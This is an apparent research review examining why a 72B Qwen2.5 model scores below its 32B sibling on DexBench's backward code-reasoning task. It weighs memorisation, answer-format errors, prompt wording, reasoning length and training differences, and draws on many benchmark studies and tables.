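Altering a common list function lowers the 32B model's score by 26 points, while altering a random program doesn't lower it, so familiarity with the original program matters. In almost all of its mistakes on the altered common functions, the model answers as if the function were unchanged.

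The evidence that this gets worse with model size is weaker. Reversion rises from 14B to 32B on all three sets of familiar-looking programs, but even the largest rise, 6.2 points on the older LeetCode problems, is less than two standard errors. A rise would also partly reflect ability, because a model can only revert if it can work out what the original program returns. On the older LeetCode problems, for example, DeepSeek-Coder's reversion rate rises from 18.5% at 7B to 29.8% at 33B, but its accuracy on the mutants also rises, from 16.1% to 24.0%.

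In these tests, accuracy on mutants falls with model size only once, by 0.7 points between the 14B and 32B Qwen models. That drop is too small to count as a reversal on 184 problems.

The reasoning models in the study rarely revert. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini get 95.5% to 99.9% of the mutants right across the four sets, with reversion of at most 3.6%. QwQ has about as many parameters as the largest Qwen2.5-Coder model, so the difference between those two must come from training or longer reasoning.

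These models still recognise familiar code. When Yang and colleagues showed each model an original list function beside its mutant and asked it to predict the output of whichever it was more confident about, o3-mini picked the original 97% of the time, about as often as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. But when o3-mini was not offered a choice, it predicted the output correctly for 99.9% of the mutants, so recognising the usual version did not determine its answers.

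### Memorised programs and memorised patterns

A model might have memorised a particular program and its output, or learned a general pattern, such as what a binary search looks like. The two LeetCode sets help to distinguish these possibilities, because a model cannot have memorised a problem that appeared after its training data ended.

Accuracy on the original programs is lower for newer problems than for older ones, by 8.3 points for the 7B Qwen2.5-Coder, 7.0 for the 14B and 4.6 for the 32B. The 7B and 32B models do no worse on the newer mutants, so some of the success on older problems probably comes from memory. But the drop shrinks as the models grow, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. For DeepSeek-Coder, the drop grows from 8.2 points at 7B to 12.3 at 33B. Reversion also persists on the newer problems, so general patterns must account for some of it.

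### Scrambled code and false comments

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on CRUXEval and on 479 items from LiveCodeBench, which uses people's solutions to LeetCode problems. Unlike the mutations, its changes preserve the program's behaviour, so the right answer stays the same. The structural changes replace meaningful names with placeholders such as `Var_1`, make conditions more roundabout and insert code that does nothing useful. The textual changes add false comments or print statements, or a plausible but wrong hint about the result.

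These results matter for DexBench because they include instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at 32B and 72B. They also cover input prediction, the task most like DexBench's backward task. The benchmarks in the previous section had input-prediction results only for models up to 34B. The table compares unaltered programs with programs that have all the structural changes at once. The altered scores are calculated from the percentage losses that Lam and colleagues report. The output-prediction scores cover programs from both sources, but the input-prediction scores cover only CRUXEval.

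| Task | Prompt | Programs | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | Direct answer | Unaltered | 42.6 | 48.4 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| | | Altered | 27.5 | 31.0 | 44.7 | 44.2 |
| | Step by step | Unaltered | 58.2 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| | | Altered | 45.5 | 54.3 | 65.6 | 72.3 |
| Input prediction | Direct answer | Unaltered | 38.8 | 50.5 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| | | Altered | 21.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 | 47.1 |
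| | Step by step | Unaltered | 51.4 | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 |
| | | Altered | 25.5 | 51.6 | 59.0 | 66.5 |

On unaltered input prediction, the two largest models, 32B and 72B, score about the same with or without written reasoning. On DexBench's backward task, by contrast, the 72B model trailed by 16 points on CRUXEval programs with a single try. When the programs are altered and the models reason step by step, as they did in DexBench, the 72B model leads by 7.5 points, about three standard errors. It therefore lost less from the alterations than the 32B model, whereas it should have lost more if larger models depended more on familiar-looking code.

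On average across structural and textual changes, larger models are also more robust at output prediction. When answering directly, the Qwen2.5 models lose 38%, 30%, 24% and 23% of their scores, from smallest to largest. Llama-3.1 loses 23% at 8B, 20% at 70B and 16% at 405B.

False hints are the exception, and CodeCrash's best support for the hypothesis. When the models answer directly, the hints make the 14B, 32B and 72B Qwen models lose 14%, 20% and 25% of their output-prediction scores. On the LiveCodeBench programs, the 32B model drops from 59.6% to 41.3% and the 72B from 54.9% to 32.6%. The larger model's resulting deficit of almost 9 points is statistically clear, but it was already about 5 points behind without the hints, and the increase in the gap could be noise. Llama-3.1 shows the opposite trend, with losses of 25%, 16% and 13% as model size increases. The effect mostly disappears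 when the Qwen models reason first. Across both sources, the 72B model then scores about 77% with the hints and the 32B about 75%. Trusting a comment is also different from relying on familiar code, and DexBench adds no false hints.

False hints affect some reasoning models much more than others. On the LiveCodeBench programs, they lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by about a point each, but lowered o3-mini's score by 28 points at its high reasoning setting.

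False comments raised direct-answer scores on input prediction by about 4% on average. Lam and colleagues explain that many inputs are correct, so a comment that wrongly dismisses part of the code can lead a model to a simple input that happens to work. DexBench's backward task also accepts many answers, so a gain or loss there may reflect a similar shortcut.

### New inputs for CRUXEval

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (April 2026), Spiess, Devanbu and Barr reported a large loss of robustness in a much stronger model. They tested 684 CRUXEval functions with ten new inputs each, leaving the code unchanged. Separately, they rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, for instance by turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and gave the variables common but irrelevant names. The table shows accuracy before and after each change, including for three small models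 distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | New inputs | Rewritten code | New variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 → 79.6 | 99.2 → 76.4 | 99.2 → 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 → 96.6 | 97.2 → 87.9 | 97.2 → 93.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 → 99.4 | 99.2 → 95.8 | 99.2 → 98.4 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 64.9 → 62.9 | 66.1 → 61.7 | 66.1 → 61.3 |
| R1-distilled 7B | 65.1 → 62.6 | 62.6 → 60.3 | 62.6 → 61.5 |
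| R1-distilled 1.5B | 38.5 → 37.5 | 40.0 → 40.5 | 40.0 → 35.5 |

GPT-5.2 loses about 20 points on new inputs and 23 on changed code. The distilled models lose at most about 5 points, but GPT-5.2 still scores higher than all of them on the altered tests.

GPT-5.2 scores higher than GPT-5 Nano on the published inputs but 17 points lower on the new ones, as the hypothesis predicts if GPT-5.2 is the larger model. It probably is, judging by the names, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed either size. The two models also come from different releases, and Spiess and colleagues used default settings, so one may have reasoned more than the other. The score of Gemini 3 Pro, another flagship model, didn't drop on the new inputs. The scores of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at 7B and 14B, the study's cleanest comparison by size, didn't drop either.

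Memorisation could explain GPT-5.2's 99%, since CRUXEval has been public since early 2024. Spiess and colleagues reworded the prompt to ask for attention to data types and possible errors, and GPT-5.2 then scored 76.2% on the published inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The gap closed because the score on the published inputs fell by 23 points. This partly supports memorisation, since the model may have learned the questions and answers in their published form and be unable to recall the answers when the wording changes. But a model that had simply memorised the answers should have kept more of them under a new prompt, and some of the lost points came from GPT-5.2 predicting errors that did not occur after it was told to consider possible errors. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano may be a compressed model that generalises better, but this is a guess and doesn't explain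 the effect of rewording.

### Does familiarity explain DexBench?

Hasanov and colleagues did not alter any programs. DexBench's programs are public, so the models are, if anything, familiar with them. If memorisation simply raises scores, it can explain why the 32B model outscored the 72B model only if the 32B model memorised more, which seems unlikely.

The results give little support to the idea that familiarity with a program explains the 72B model's deficit on the backward task. A model that associates a program with its usual inputs might repeat one of them instead of working out an input that reaches the new branch. If this caused the deficit, it should be largest on the best-known programs. HumanEval's problems have circulated since 2021, while CRUXEval's are machine-written functions from 2024, all named `f`. With five tries, the deficit is the same on both. With one try, it is 7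 points larger on HumanEval, but that difference has a standard error of about 8 points. Familiarity also doesn't easily account for the forward task, where the two models are nearly tied on the same familiar programs.

A direct test would be to run both Qwen2.5 models on three versions of DexBench: the published programs, mutants that look almost the same but need a different input to reach the target branch, and new randomly generated programs. If the hypothesis is right, the 72B model's deficit should grow on the mutants and disappear on the random programs. On the mutants, the 72B model should also more often give an input that would have reached the branch in the published program.

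The mutants alone would not be enough. With 298 programs and one try each, the difference between the two models' drops would have a standard error of about 6 points before accounting for pairing, so only a difference of 11 points or more would be clear. And if the 72B model lost more on the mutants but stayed just as far behind on the random programs, its lower robustness and lower accuracy relative to the 32B model would have different causes.

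## Experiments that change the prompt, the answer format or the length of reasoning

A larger model can also score lower because of the way a test collects its answers. Take DexBench's backward task on the list-adding function from the first section, where `[3, -4]` is a right answer. A model that understands the function can still fail in several ways:

- It reasons for so long that it reaches the token limit before it answers.
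- It returns an empty reply.
- It writes `3, -4` without the brackets, and Python raises an error because the function takes only one argument.
- It misreads the instruction and aims for the `if` on line 4 instead of the line inside it.
- It finds `[3, -4]`, carries on checking, and ends up with a wrong answer.

All of these score zero, just like a failure to follow the loop. They can cause a reversal only if they affect the larger model more than the smaller one.

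### Format errors in small and large models

Smaller models usually make more format errors. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that the scoring script for a general-knowledge test could not read 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of a 31B model's. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) gives an example from CRUXEval's output prediction task, in which the 0.5B Qwen2.5-Coder model copied the question marks that stood for the missing output instead of replacing them.

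But there are large exceptions. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They scored the replies once with a script that looked for this phrase and once with a language model that judged whether the answer was correct. The judge agreed with human raters 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the script's score was 7.0 points below the judge's for Qwen3-8B and 23.8 points below it for Qwen3-32B. The 32B model could therefore score 15 points higher than the 8B under the judge and still score lower under the script. On open-ended maths, the script's score was 5.4 points below the judge's for Llama-3 8B and 30.4 points below it for Llama-3 70B.

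These two large losses have different causes. The script usually found Qwen3-32B's answer but rejected it because the wording didn't match the answer key. DexBench's backward task avoids this problem because it runs the model's input instead of comparing text. Llama-3 70B mostly failed to use the required format, which DexBench would also mark wrong.

Newer models still have these problems. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports nearly 30% parsing failures for Google's Gemma 4 26B, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failures came mainly from output that exceeded the token limit.

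### Hakim's brevity experiment

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that writing too much lowers large models' scores. Hakim tested 31 models, from 0.5B to 405B parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks: school maths (GSM8K), reading comprehension (BoolQ), school science (ARC-Easy), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and harder science and maths (MMLU-STEM). On 715 problems, models of 70B and above beat models of up to 10B by more than 5 percentage points on average. On 115 problems (7.7%), the smaller models led by more than 5 points, and by 28.4 points on average.

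Hakim then ran seven models on those 115 problems with three prompts. The control prompt did not ask for a short answer. The brief prompt allowed 50 words for a maths problem, 10 words for a reading question, and a letter plus one sentence for a multiple-choice question. The direct prompt asked for only the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent. Some of the small models' scores are calculated from the reported changes and gaps.

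| Prompt | Three small models | Four large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |
| Direct | 69.5 | 61.7 | 7.8 |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and cut their median reply from 197 tokens to 78. It also put them ahead of the small models by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 15.9 on MMLU-STEM, though these results come from only 13 and 11 problems. The direct prompt narrowed the gap further only because it lowered the small models' accuracy more than the large models'.

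Hakim concludes that the large models could solve these problems all along and that long answers led them into mistakes. The main objection is that Hakim chose the 115 problems because the small models had done better on them. If every model had a 50% chance of solving a problem, the small models would still lead by more than 5 points about 40% of the time. (Hakim's text gives 10 small and 11 large models, while the list of models contains 19 and 4, but the figure is about 40% either way.) So the 115 problems probably include some on which the large models were merely unlucky. Retesting with any new prompt should then raise the large models' scores and lower the small models' scores, as happened here.

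The small models lost only 3.1 points, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. But the experiment didn't test a reworded prompt without a length limit, or the brief prompt on problems that the large models had won. Hakim also chose the four large models partly because they seemed especially prone to overlong answers, and therefore describes the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

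The brief prompt also changed the answer format by asking for a letter on multiple-choice problems. The control prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", but the scoring script looked for a letter, so a model that explained the right answer without giving its letter got no credit. With the brief prompt, the gap fell from 71.4 to 18.8 points on ARC-Easy and from 56.0 to 21.6 on CommonsenseQA.

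On BoolQ, by contrast, the control prompt already told models to answer only "Yes" or "No", and the gap barely changed, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim attributes this to reading questions needing longer answers. However, BoolQ hardly tests brevity, because its brief prompt also asked for a reason, which invited a longer answer than the control did. Hakim checked the script on 200 random replies, and it read 98.5% of them correctly. But errors that are rare overall could be common among problems selected because large models failed them.

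Even if Hakim is right about these problems, the explanation may not apply to DexBench. None of Hakim's five benchmarks tests code. DexBench also tells models to write out their reasoning, while Hakim's control prompts do not ask for step-by-step reasoning. And Hakim counts Qwen2.5-32B among the four large models that write too much, but on DexBench it is the smaller model and outperforms Qwen2.5-72B. Hakim did not test the 72B model, so we can't tell whether long answers hurt its performance more than the 32B model's.

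### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Asking for reasoning lowered the smallest model's score most on code-writing tasks. The workshop paper *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) added a comment to HumanEval problems that told the model to think step by step before writing the function. The table shows the percentage of the 164 problems that each Qwen2.5-Coder model solved.

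| Variant | Prompt | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Direct | 64.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| | Step by step | 49.4 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| Base | Direct | 9.8 | 17.7 | 15.9 |
| | Step by step | 23.2 | 34.1 | 44.5 |

The comment lowered the instruction-tuned 1.5B model's score by 15.2 points but made no significant difference at 7B or 14B. Replies were limited to 512 tokens, and at 1.5B the share that reached this limit without a complete block of code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of those replies passed. Ghoshal and colleagues calculate that this increase explains only about a third of the loss. The pass rate also fell among replies that fitted within the limit, from 66.7% to 52.3%.

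A small change in the prompt altered the ranking of the base models. The 14B model solved three fewer problems than the 7B with the direct prompt, a difference that could easily be chance, but 17 more with the added comment. Anyone who had used only the direct prompt might have reported that scores stop rising at 7B.

### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Models trained to reason at length can use up even a very high token limit. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, allowed seven such models 32,000 tokens per reply and counted how often they used them all without starting an answer. Qwen3-8B did so on 21.4% of tasks, averaged over six sets of code problems. The rate fell sharply at 14B and again at 32B, and the 32B model almost never ran out of tokens on CRUXEval. Qwen3-32B was also post-trained differently, so size may not be the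 only reason. Across all seven models, 94% of the replies that ran out contained a long stretch of repeated text.

Models had more trouble with CRUXEval's input prediction than with its output prediction. Several 7B and 8B models often ran out of tokens while looking for an input, even though the answer would have been short. The same could happen on DexBench's backward task, but larger Qwen3 models run out less often, which would favour them over smaller ones.

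Requests for shorter reasoning also had the opposite effect to the one Hakim reports. One of Twist and colleagues' prompts told the model not to reason step by step but to briefly consider a few points such as inputs and edge cases. It reduced how often Qwen3-8B ran out of tokens from 21.4% to 3.6%, with little change in accuracy. The same prompt, and another that asked for concise reasoning, lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 17 to 19 points. On CRUXEval, reasoning raised the three Qwen3 models' scores by 34 points on average, so cutting it short could lower them substantially. Forcing the models to answer after a few thousand tokens did less harm, and they kept most of the benefit of reasoning on CRUXEval.

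The Qwen2.5 models in DexBench write much less than this, at least on simple problems. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction-tuned versions of both on 14 arithmetic and list tasks, such as sorting numbers or finding a median. The 72B model's replies averaged 339 tokens, against 261 for the smaller model. The 72B model followed the answer format slightly less often (97.1% of the time against 99.3%) but still scored 2 points higher. Both averages are well below 512 tokens, so truncation probably doesn't explain the DexBench gap unless the limit was very low or reasoning about code took many more tokens.

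A tight token limit would lower scores more for the reasoning models in DexBench, such as QwQ-32B. In the same study, a limit of 1,024 tokens reduced the score of Phi-4-reasoning, a 14B Microsoft model, from 72.2% to 53.5%.

### DexBench's prompt test

Hasanov and colleagues tested two closed models, GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4, on the forward task with a different prompt. The prompt came from CRISPE, an earlier method for predicting which lines run, and required the model to choose from a list of possible answers. Both models did consistently well with it across the three sources of programs.

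When Hasanov and colleagues removed the list of options, GPT-5 Mini's score dropped by 25% and Grok-4's by a reported 677.6%. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that Grok-4's score with the list was almost eight times its score without it. That would mean it scored at most 13% without the list. Yet it averaged about 73% under DexBench's ordinary prompt, which also has no list. Even if 677.6% is a misprint for 67.8%, Grok-4 scored at most 32% without the list.

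Changing only the wording of the prompt can shift a strong model's score by at least 40 points, more than twice the 16-point gap between the two Qwen2.5 models on the CRUXEval backward task. Hasanov and colleagues didn't test other wordings of the backward prompt or try the new forward prompt on either Qwen model, so their results don't show whether the prompt caused the Qwen gap.

### What went wrong in the closed models' answers

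Hasanov and colleagues also read the closed models' failed answers and sorted the errors into ten categories. The table groups seven of these, including mistakes in arithmetic or in following a branch, as "other".

| Model | Task | Empty or incomplete | Wrong format | Misread prompt | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Forward | 90 | 0 | 57 | 76 | 223 |
| | Backward | 81 | 22 | 18 | 6 | 127 |
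| GPT-5 Mini | Forward | 40 | 0 | 4 | 44 | 88 |
| | Backward | 33 | 39 | 0 | 5 | 77 |
| Grok-4 | Forward | 0 | 0 | 7 | 81 | 88 |
| | Backward | 0 | 11 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forward | 2 | 0 | 4 | 77 | 83 |
| | Backward | 6 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 23 |

On the backward task, 72 of GPT-5 Mini's 77 errors and 103 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 127 were empty or incomplete replies or answers in the wrong format. These two models' backward scores are therefore a poor measure of how often they reasoned wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4 had only seven such errors, so most of its failures were mistakes about the program or the task.

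All 73 format errors occurred on the backward task. Typically, the model gave a list where the function needed separate arguments. Models seem to handle the forward task's JSON lists more easily. *ATLAS* (2025), a test of scientific reasoning, likewise found that models almost always wrote valid JSON once they reached an answer, while the share of replies that hit the token limit varied widely.

In 217 of the 482 cases of the most common forward error, the model listed a line that the coverage tool does not count as executable. Coverage tools normally ignore a bare `else:`, for example, because it contains nothing to run. A model could follow the program correctly and still be marked wrong for including that line.

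### Could format errors explain the Qwen gap?

Qwen2.5-72B falls behind on the backward task, which is also the task where format errors occur. If the two Qwen models were equally good at finding inputs and the 32B model never returned an unusable answer, the 72B model would have to return unusable answers on 28% of CRUXEval items and 36% of HumanEval items to produce the observed first-try scores. Those rates are high but possible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash returned empty or badly formatted answers on 103 of DexBench's 445 items (23%).

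A format error that occurs only with certain kinds of argument could also explain why extra tries helped the 72B model little on the CRUXEval programs but more on PythonSaga. The two models tied on CRUXEval's input prediction when Lam and colleagues tested them with different prompts, so the 72B model may fall behind only on DexBench's task or with its prompt.

The main evidence against this explanation is that the 72B model almost always followed the format in the arithmetic tests. But those tests only required it to put one answer in a box, which is simpler than writing out arguments for a different function each time.

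### A rerun that would separate the causes

Rerunning the two Qwen2.5 models on all 445 items would show whether the 72B model reasons worse or only loses marks in the ways listed above. With five tries per item, each version of the backward prompt would need 4,450 replies across both models.

1. Run the instruction-tuned versions of both models at the same numerical precision, with DexBench's original prompts. Set the token limit high enough that fewer than 5% of replies reach it, as *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* recommends.
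2. Sort the failed backward replies by script into those that reached the limit, those that were empty, those without answer tags, those whose arguments the function can't accept, and those whose input ran but missed the target branch. *Debugging code world models* (2026) made a simpler split of this kind on CRUXEval, between wrong predictions and replies that ran out of tokens.
3. Recover the badly formatted answers. A second request should show a model the original reply without the program, and ask it to copy the final answer into a JSON object with one field for each argument. Leaving out the program makes it harder to solve the problem afresh.
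4. Change the instruction to name the line that must run, such as line 5, instead of the `if` above it.
5. Test a reworded prompt that asks for the same thing, and a prompt that asks for brief reasoning. The reworded prompt shows how far scores move for no particular reason, which Hakim's experiment could not show.

The recovery step has worked elsewhere. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) found that under tight token limits, about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models contained no readable answer. When the models had room to finish and a separate request extracted their choice, at least 96% of the answers were usable. A script should also save the raw text, because odd formats can be informative. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) traced Qwen3-8B's high rate of format errors to replies that gave a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", instead of only the total.

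If the backward gap closes once badly formatted answers are counted, the reversal was mostly due to answer format. If it closes only when the prompt names the line that must run, the 72B model was misreading the instruction. If the brief prompt helps the 72B model clearly more than the reworded one does, overlong reasoning is the likely cause. But if the 72B model's inputs run without error and still miss the branch more often under every prompt, the model is worse at this kind of program reasoning.

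These comparisons should cover every item, not just those with readable answers. If the 72B model tends to break the format on difficult programs, its readable answers will come mostly from easy ones, and scoring only those would overstate its accuracy.

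## Comparisons of training data and post-training

Even if Qwen2.5-72B does reason worse than Qwen2.5-32B on DexBench's backward task, its size may not be the cause, because models in the same family can also differ in training. Researchers who changed only the training of a 7B model raised or lowered its score on CRUXEval's input prediction task by 20 points, about as much as the gap between the two Qwen models on the backward task.

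### What Alibaba and Meta disclose

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes one recipe for the whole series and says little about individual sizes.

| Stage | Disclosed for the series | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 trillion tokens, including data from the maths and code branches and text written by 72B Qwen2 models | Share of code; whether every size saw every token |
| Training settings | Formulas for learning rate and batch size, fitted to dense models of 44M to 14B parameters | Values used at 32B and 72B |
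| Fine-tuning on example answers | Over 1 million examples, two passes | Any differences between sizes |
| Training on pairs of good and bad answers | About 150,000 pairs, one pass | Whether each size sampled its own answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Eight sampled answers per prompt, scored by a reward model | Number of prompts and steps; size of the reward model |

These disclosures do not distinguish between the 32B and 72B models. The Qwen Team also says that the first round of fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-Turbo, which is available only through Alibaba's service, used the same data and number of steps as for the other Qwen2.5 models. This suggests a common fine-tuning recipe.

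A common recipe can still suit one model size better than another. Some of the pretraining text came from a 72B model of the previous generation, which is more than twice the size of the 32B model but no larger than the new 72B model. The formulas for the training settings also cover models only up to 14B, so the Qwen Team had to extrapolate about twofold for the 32B model and fivefold for the 72B. Either fact could narrow the gap between the two models, but neither is a reason to expect a particular weakness at finding inputs.

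Meta discloses more about its data mix. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), code makes up about 17% of the tokens in Llama 3.1's pretraining data, and maths and reasoning another 25%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 15.6 trillion training tokens for the 405B model. In post-training, Meta fine-tuned on example answers, sampled several answers and kept the best, and trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

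Meta also used the 405B model to improve the 8B and 70B models during post-training, but had no stronger Llama 3.1 model to improve the 405B. This should reduce the gain in scores at the largest size, although Llama 3.1's scores on L0-Bench still rose by 20 points between 70B and 405B. The paper's results are all for Llama 3.1, so they don't cover DexBench's two Llama models.

### The Qwen siblings on other coding tests

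According to the Qwen Team's own scores, the 72B model does not trail on ordinary coding tests. It should trail there too if it had poorer training in code.

| Test of writing code | Base 32B | Base 72B | Tuned 32B | Tuned 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 58.5 | 59.1 | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter checks) | 52.4 | 51.2 | – | – |
| MBPP | 84.5 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 88.2 |
| MBPP+ (stricter checks) | 67.2 | 69.2 | – | – |
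| MultiPL-E (several languages) | 59.4 | 60.5 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | – | 51.2 | 55.5 |

The 72B model leads in six of the nine comparisons. Its largest deficit, 1.8 points on HumanEval, is three problems out of 164. It also scores higher (84.1% against 79.5%) on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The higher IFEval score is some evidence that the model doesn't have a general problem with answer formats.

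But its lead averages only half a point across the five base-model comparisons, and the two tuned models tie at 83.1% on MATH, a test of competition maths. When two models from the same family are this close, a modest difference in training or prompting could put either one ahead. A 16-point gap like the one on DexBench's backward task would require a much larger difference.

Writing code is also a different skill from reasoning about programs. *CodeReasoner* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, though it uses the code-specialised 32B model instead of the ordinary one. On CRUXEval's input prediction, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 83.4% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 74.6%, a gap of more than four standard errors. The 72B model led on output prediction, by 79.5% to 75.2%, and on LiveCodeBench's input prediction, by 69.5% to 67.8%.

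The 8.8-point gap probably comes from the Coder model's extra code training rather than its smaller size, because the ordinary 32B model only tied with the 72B model on this task in Lam and colleagues' tests. Extra code training can therefore put a 32B model well ahead of the 72B model on a task that requires an input, at least on one set of programs.

### DexBench's reasoning models

DexBench includes two pairs of models that are close in size but differ in post-training. Each pair has a general-purpose model and a reasoning model from the same developer: Mistral Small and Magistral Small, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. The table gives pass@5 scores in percent, with the general-purpose model first.

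| Programs | Pair | Forward | Backward | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval | Mistral, Magistral | 69.8, 62.4 | 63.4, 34.2 | 43.6, 21.5 |
| CRUXEval | Qwen2.5, QwQ | 71.1, 53.4 | 79.5, 63.1 | 57.0, 33.2 |
| HumanEval | Mistral, Magistral | 35.0, 40.0 | 61.0, 30.0 | 20.0, 16.0 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5, QwQ | 37.0, 38.0 | 77.0, 76.0 | 31.0, 25.0 |
| PythonSaga | Mistral, Magistral | 6.4, 14.9 | 53.2, 36.2 | 2.1, 4.3 |
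| PythonSaga | Qwen2.5, QwQ | 8.5, 2.1 | 55.3, 80.9 | 6.4, 2.1 |

Hasanov and colleagues report that the general-purpose models win by an average of 63.9% and 47.9% on CRUXEval and HumanEval. This sounds like one figure for each set of programs, or like a gap in percentage points, but it is neither. Each figure is the relative gain for one pair, averaged over both sets:

$$\text{Mistral pair: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\tfrac{43.6}{21.5}-1\right)+\left(\tfrac{20}{16}-1\right)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(103\%+25\%) \approx 64\%$$

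$$\text{Qwen pair: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\tfrac{57.0}{33.2}-1\right)+\left(\tfrac{31}{25}-1\right)\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(72\%+24\%) \approx 48\%$$

The general-purpose models lead by 22 and 24 percentage points on the CRUXEval items and by 4 and 6 points on HumanEval. The CRUXEval gaps are about six standard errors each, while the HumanEval gaps are each less than one and could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B score within a point of each other on both HumanEval tasks, so their joint scores differ only because of which items each model happened to get right on both tasks. With a single try, QwQ-32B has the higher joint score on HumanEval, 13% to 8%.

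At least for QwQ, Hasanov and colleagues go too far in concluding that this kind of post-training does not carry over to reasoning about program execution. QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B by 36 points on L0-Bench's execution traces and got nearly all of Yang and colleagues' altered programs right. Some evidence does support their conclusion, such as the thinking version of Qwen3-4B doing worse than the ordinary one on SWE-QA, but its questions are about whole codebases.

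In DexBench, the reasoning models fall furthest behind on the programs from CRUXEval. On the harder PythonSaga programs, QwQ reached 38 of the 47 target branches and Qwen2.5-32B reached 26. Easy programs therefore can't explain the reasoning models' DexBench result, even though *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that CRUXEval's simple programs make models look better at code reasoning than they are.

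Unusable answers seem to explain Magistral's low backward score better than a weaker ability to follow programs does. On the CRUXEval items, its first-try forward score is only 2 points below Mistral Small's, but its backward score is 18.5%, compared with 43.6% for Mistral Small and 12.8% for a 3B Llama model. A model that had become worse at following programs should have scored noticeably lower on both tasks.

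QwQ's partial-credit scores are also suspicious. QwQ produces a fully correct list of lines for 20% of the CRUXEval items on its first try, while the small models almost never do. Yet when Hasanov and colleagues gave credit for partly correct lists, QwQ scored lower than the small models. Its other answers must therefore have been very far off, as they would be if many were empty or cut short.

### Training on execution traces

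Experiments that hold model size fixed are better evidence about training than comparisons between released models. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on records of real executions. They took about 300,000 Python functions and generated around six inputs for each, using a language model and a program that tries random inputs. They ran the functions and recorded the variables at each step.

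Without this training, the model scored 37.8% on CRUXEval's output prediction. Fine-tuning it to give the output directly raised the score to 49.3%, and fine-tuning it to first write out which variables change on each line raised it to 79.7%, close to GPT-4's 82%. Most of the gain therefore depends on the model writing out these changes when it answers.

The method also works on much longer executions. One version of the model replaces its record of the variables at each step instead of adding to a list. It followed a binary counter correctly through 14,055 consecutive steps.

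The effect is much smaller when traces are only part of the training mix and the model doesn't write them at test time. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of ordinary coding examples in which traces made up 5% or 10%. Output prediction scores rose from 36.4% to between 38.0% and 38.8%. Merely including execution data in a general recipe would probably not produce a gap as large as DexBench's.

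### CodeI/O and CodeReasoner

In *CodeI/O*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain in ordinary language how they predict a function's inputs and outputs. They converted about 455,000 code files into executable functions, ran them on generated inputs, and had another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write the explanations. This produced 3.5 million examples, split about evenly between input and output prediction. They trained four base models on these examples and then on a general set of instructions. For comparison, they trained the same four base models on the general instructions alone.

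Tang and colleagues used far fewer examples but added reinforcement learning. They had a language model write short test programs around each of Python's built-in methods, with randomly chosen combinations of loops and conditions. QwQ-32B then generated reasoning to predict the programs' inputs and outputs, and they kept only the reasoning whose predictions proved correct when they ran the code. They trained smaller models to imitate about 17,000 of these examples. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each model generated five answers per prompt and received a reward only for correct answers within 4,096 tokens.

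The table gives CRUXEval scores, in percent, before and after each kind of training. For CodeI/O, "before" means after general instruction tuning alone.

| Training | Model | Output prediction | Input prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution traces | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8 → 79.7 | – |
| CodeI/O | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 → 53.3 | 44.5 → 50.1 |
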